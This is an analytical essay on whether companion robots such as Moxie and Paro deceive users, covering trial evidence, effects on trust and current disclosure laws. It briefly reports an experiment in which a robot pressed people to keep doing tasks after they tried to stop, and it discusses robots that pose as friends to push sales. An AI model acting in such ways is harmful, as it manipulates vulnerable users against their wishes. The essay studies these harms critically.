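The best-known documented case of distress at losing a robot involves Moxie, a small talking robot for children that cost about $800 and depended on its maker's servers. In December 2024 the company, Embodied, announced that it had failed to raise enough money and that the robots would soon stop working. Parents posted videos of children crying as they said goodbye, and the company gave them a letter to help explain the news. Embodied later released software that let owners with some technical skill run a Moxie from a computer at home.

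The videos show that some children were upset, but not how many or for how long. Parents are more likely to film a child in tears than one who shrugs and goes off to play.

There is similar evidence from adults. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, filmed people with dementia using Paro and found that a small group became angry, in some cases because someone had taken the robot away. Berzuk and colleagues report that when the chatbot Replika lost its erotic features in 2023, the outcry was severe enough for the company to post information about suicide prevention.

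It is much less clear that deception caused the distress. A child can be heartbroken over a lost teddy bear that never claimed to love her, and Replika's users knew they were talking to software. Blaming deception for the tears over Moxie would require evidence that children who thought the robot cared about them took its loss harder than children who didn't. If there was no difference, Moxie would still be a good reason to regulate toys that stop working when a company runs out of money, but that problem is separate from deception.

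### Trust between people

Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, thinks the debate has focused too much on the individual user. Cooperation depends on people expecting each other to be truthful by default. Social robots exploit this expectation through smiles, eye contact and sympathetic voices, and he suggests two ways this could weaken the expectation.

Sætra thinks deception by robots could reduce trust between people in two ways. First, people who discover that they have been deceived learn to be less trusting, and their distrust could spread from robots to other people. The second process is much slower. If responding to social signals makes people easy to exploit, those who are less sensitive to these signals will do better, and over time culture, and even evolution, could favour distrust. He thinks this second process could happen even if nobody noticed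 the deception.

Sætra says that the size of the effect needs empirical research, so this harm is speculative too. His own example of a white lie also suggests that the effect may be small. If a man always says that his partner's outfit looks good, she stops trusting his opinion of outfits but still trusts him about other things. People may be just as selective about robots. An owner who learns that her robot's sympathy was scripted might stop believing sympathetic robots, which would be sensible and would not threaten her friendships.

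The learning argument also works only if people discover that they were deceived. A woman who dies believing that her robot loved her has learned nothing that would make her trust her neighbours less.

### What robot pets do for people

The largest trial of Paro compared it with a Paro whose robotic features were disabled. Moyle and colleagues recruited 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia, and randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. In nine homes, 138 people had a working Paro for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. In ten homes, 140 people had the same sessions with the disabled Paro. The other 137 had usual care. A research assistant handed over the seal, left, and returned at the end to collect it, so that a person's help would not account for the result.

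People looked at the working seal much more than at the disabled one, and talked a little more. Compared with usual care, the working seal slightly increased their pleasure and reduced the agitation visible on video, but ratings by care staff showed no difference in agitation. After ten weeks, it was not significantly better than the disabled seal for mood or agitation. It had given more pleasure in the first week, but that advantage faded, and there was little sign of lasting benefit five weeks after the sessions ended.

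Other trials show similar results. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, reviewed 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants, including children with autism as well as older people. Of the seven outcomes they could pool, only neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as agitation and anxiety in dementia, improved significantly. The effect was 0.44 on a scale where 0.2 is small and 0.5 moderate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.84. When they repeated the analysis leaving out each of the six studies in turn, the effect was no longer significant in five of the six repeats. Results for depression, quality of life and the other outcomes favoured the robots but could have been due to chance. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine use.

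*Digital bridges to social connection* pooled two studies of robotic pets in long-term care and found that they reduced loneliness compared with no treatment. Two studies of conversational robots showed no clear effect. Two studies are not many, but if the difference is real, we can't assume that the conversational robots now coming onto the market reduce loneliness just because robotic pets do.

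Even a modest benefit might justify some deception if the deception produced it. In *Emotional wellbeing sealed with deception*, Turja recalls an example from a talk by Paro's inventor. A therapist offers the seal to a restless patient and says that it wanted to see her. The patient, now calmer, asks whether it really did, and the therapist says yes. Turja would have preferred an answer like "Well, it is a robot", but she wonders whether the patient would still have benefited.

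The trial of the disabled seal partly answers this argument. If most of the improvement in mood comes from holding something soft, a care home can have it without a robot that cries for attention or a therapist who lies. Moyle and colleagues say that a soft toy may be enough when money is short. But they didn't ask residents what they believed the seal was, and some may have taken the disabled one for a sleeping animal. So the trial is better evidence that residents don't need the robot's behaviour than that they don't need the illusion of a living animal.

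### A calculation with invented numbers

Sceptics often say that few people hold false beliefs about robots, while critics often say that the people who do are vulnerable. Both could be right, and this table uses made-up numbers to show how the two claims combine.

| | Ordinary adults with a companion robot | People with dementia who use a robot pet |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who hold a false belief about it | 0.5% | 30% |
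| People who hold the belief | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of believers whom the belief harms | 1% | 20% |
| People harmed | 50 | 600 |

The belief is 60 times as common in the dementia group, but there are 100 times as many ordinary users, so most believers are ordinary adults. The harm still falls mostly on people with dementia, because of the assumption in the fourth row that the belief harms a larger share of believers in that group. If it harmed only 1% of them, the rate assumed for ordinary believers, 30 would be harmed, fewer than among ordinary adults. If the rate for ordinary believers were 12% instead, 600 people in each group would be harmed.

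Among people who hold a false belief about a robot, the share harmed by it is the figure most worth finding out. Companies know roughly how many robots they have sold, and researchers could measure beliefs with a careful study. But it would take a different kind of study to show how often a false belief leaves someone worse off than she would have been without it. Guesses could reasonably range from one believer in 10,000 to one in five, a 2,000-fold difference that far exceeds the uncertainty about the number of users.

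The table also gives equal weight to everyone harmed, though a resident who misses lunch for a week because she won't leave her robot seal has lost more than an adult who buys a hat for one. Some believers are also better off. If the belief comforted 1,000 of the 3,000 people with dementia, a care home would have to set that against the 600. But it should count only those whose comfort depended on the belief, and the Queensland trial and the Swedish homes, where belief didn't necessarily change behaviour, both suggest there may not be many.

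### Acting early or waiting

Waiting to regulate is defensible. Companion robots are a small part of the market, the trials have found neither great benefit nor great harm, and regulators writing a rule today would have to guess what the products will be like in five years. Rules are also hard to repeal. If Paro comforts even a tenth of the people who hold it, a ban would deprive them of that comfort to prevent a harm that nobody has measured.

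Sharkey and Sharkey reply that people should try to foresee the risks before robots become too entrenched for anyone to prevent or even limit their use. In 1980, the British writer David Collingridge described the general problem that a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is still easy to change, and by the time they are obvious, it has become difficult to change. Carli, in *Social robotics and deception*, adds that companies are developing these robots much faster than researchers can study their side effects. Where an experiment would be unethical, as with babies, proof of harm would have to come from families already using the robots.

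So far companion robots have not become very entrenched. Moxie disappeared after a few years, and Sony is ending sales of aibo in Japan. But a nursing home that cuts two night carers because its residents have robots may find it very hard to hire them back. This suggests that early action should focus more on care standards than on the design of robot seals. Carli mentions a report for the Council of Europe that raises the possibility of a right to meaningful human contact. Such a right would help a neglected resident without anyone having to prove that her robot had deceived her.

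Sharkey and Sharkey would go further and put the burden of proof on makers and sellers, as with medicines. They would prohibit robots for babies, young children and vulnerable older people unless there was convincing evidence that the robots improved wellbeing. Robots that passed ethical checks could carry a quality mark. They also propose a law to stop robots that pose as friends from using people's data to manipulate them into buying things, and limits on advertisements that exaggerate what a robot can do.

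The default prohibition would be severe. Paro has been studied in more trials than almost any other companion robot, yet it might well fail the test on Kim and Jeon's reading of the evidence. A stuffed seal would face no test, though it could mislead the same residents and comfort them about as well. Amanda Sharkey was more lenient in her earlier paper with Wood, where they thought the likely benefits could justify the risks, and that if the evidence improved, people with dementia might even have a claim to be given the robot.

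There is a stronger case for putting the ban on manipulative selling first. It could be adopted without settling whether robots deceive, patients who like their robot seals could keep them, and honest companies would lose very little.

### Rules already in force

Three sets of rules written mainly with software in mind also reach some physical robots.

| Rule | In force since | What users must be told | A toy that talks using a language model | Paro |
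|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | That they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Covered | Probably covered, unless its nature counts as obvious |
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | 1 January 2026 | That it is AI, if a reasonable person would think it was human | Probably covered, if it keeps up a relationship over many conversations | Not covered, since it has no language |
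| China's measures on human-like AI services | 15 July 2026 | That they are dealing with AI and not a person | Probably covered | Probably not covered, since it imitates a seal |

The European exception depends on what would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard a four-year-old does not meet. Under the Act's preamble, providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is meant for them. A separate article, in force since February 2025, bans AI that exploits such vulnerabilities to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban is close to the British principle against exploiting vulnerable users, but it does not cover most whimpering toys because they are unlikely to cause significant harm.

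California's law requires more of companies when they know that a user is a minor. They must disclose that the chatbot is AI, repeat this at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, suggest a break, and take steps to keep sexual material away from the child. Companies must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and people harmed by a violation can sue. The law exempts voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. A toy that says "I love you" probably wouldn't qualify for that exemption, but the three-hour reminder would rarely reach four-year-olds, since few of them talk to one toy for that long.

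China's rules focus more on dependence. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and for companies to step in when a user showed signs of relying too heavily on the service. It also required a guardian's consent before a child could use a service for emotional companionship.

The notices in all three address whether the user is dealing with a machine, but the disputed belief is usually a different one, such as that the robot cares about the user. Caleb knew that Ava was a machine, and the girl whose toy says it loves her may know that it runs on batteries. A company could give all these notices and still sell a robot that tells a lonely man it missed him.

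### Whether reminders work

Scheutz once proposed a stronger reminder, a law requiring robots to keep telling people that they are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that reminders prevent attachment, and add that reminders could spoil the comfort some patients get from a robot pet.

Berzuk and colleagues give reasons to expect little from reminding people that a robot is a machine. People respond to faces and lifelike movement partly by instinct, and they form one-sided relationships with television characters they know are fictional. In one experiment, a robot pressed people to continue with a series of dull tasks after they had tried to stop. Almost half obeyed, although they knew they could leave at any time. Some said they gave in because it was a machine and, they thought, couldn't respond to anything new.

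These are arguments from related cases, since the experiment didn't test a reminder. Whether a reminder works also depends on what it is for. An adult who already knows what she bought mostly doesn't need one. A woman with advanced dementia may forget it within the hour, and if she believes that the seal is alive, hearing the truth again each afternoon could be cruel. A child of seven might learn something from it, particularly if it came from a parent rather than the toy.

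Notices should work better for facts that people don't know and can act on. Someone who learns that a remote operator can see through her robot's cameras can shut the bedroom door. Learning that the robot has no feelings might make her like it less, but it gives her no similar precaution to take.

Berzuk and colleagues therefore don't want to leave users to protect themselves. They compare robot companies with bars, which profit from selling drink and so, under the Canadian law the paper discusses, owe drunk customers some care. A company that profits from a child's attachment to a robot might likewise owe the child's family some care when the company shuts down. A bankrupt company can't pay damages, so this duty would have to apply before the sale, for example by requiring that the robot can keep working without the company's servers.
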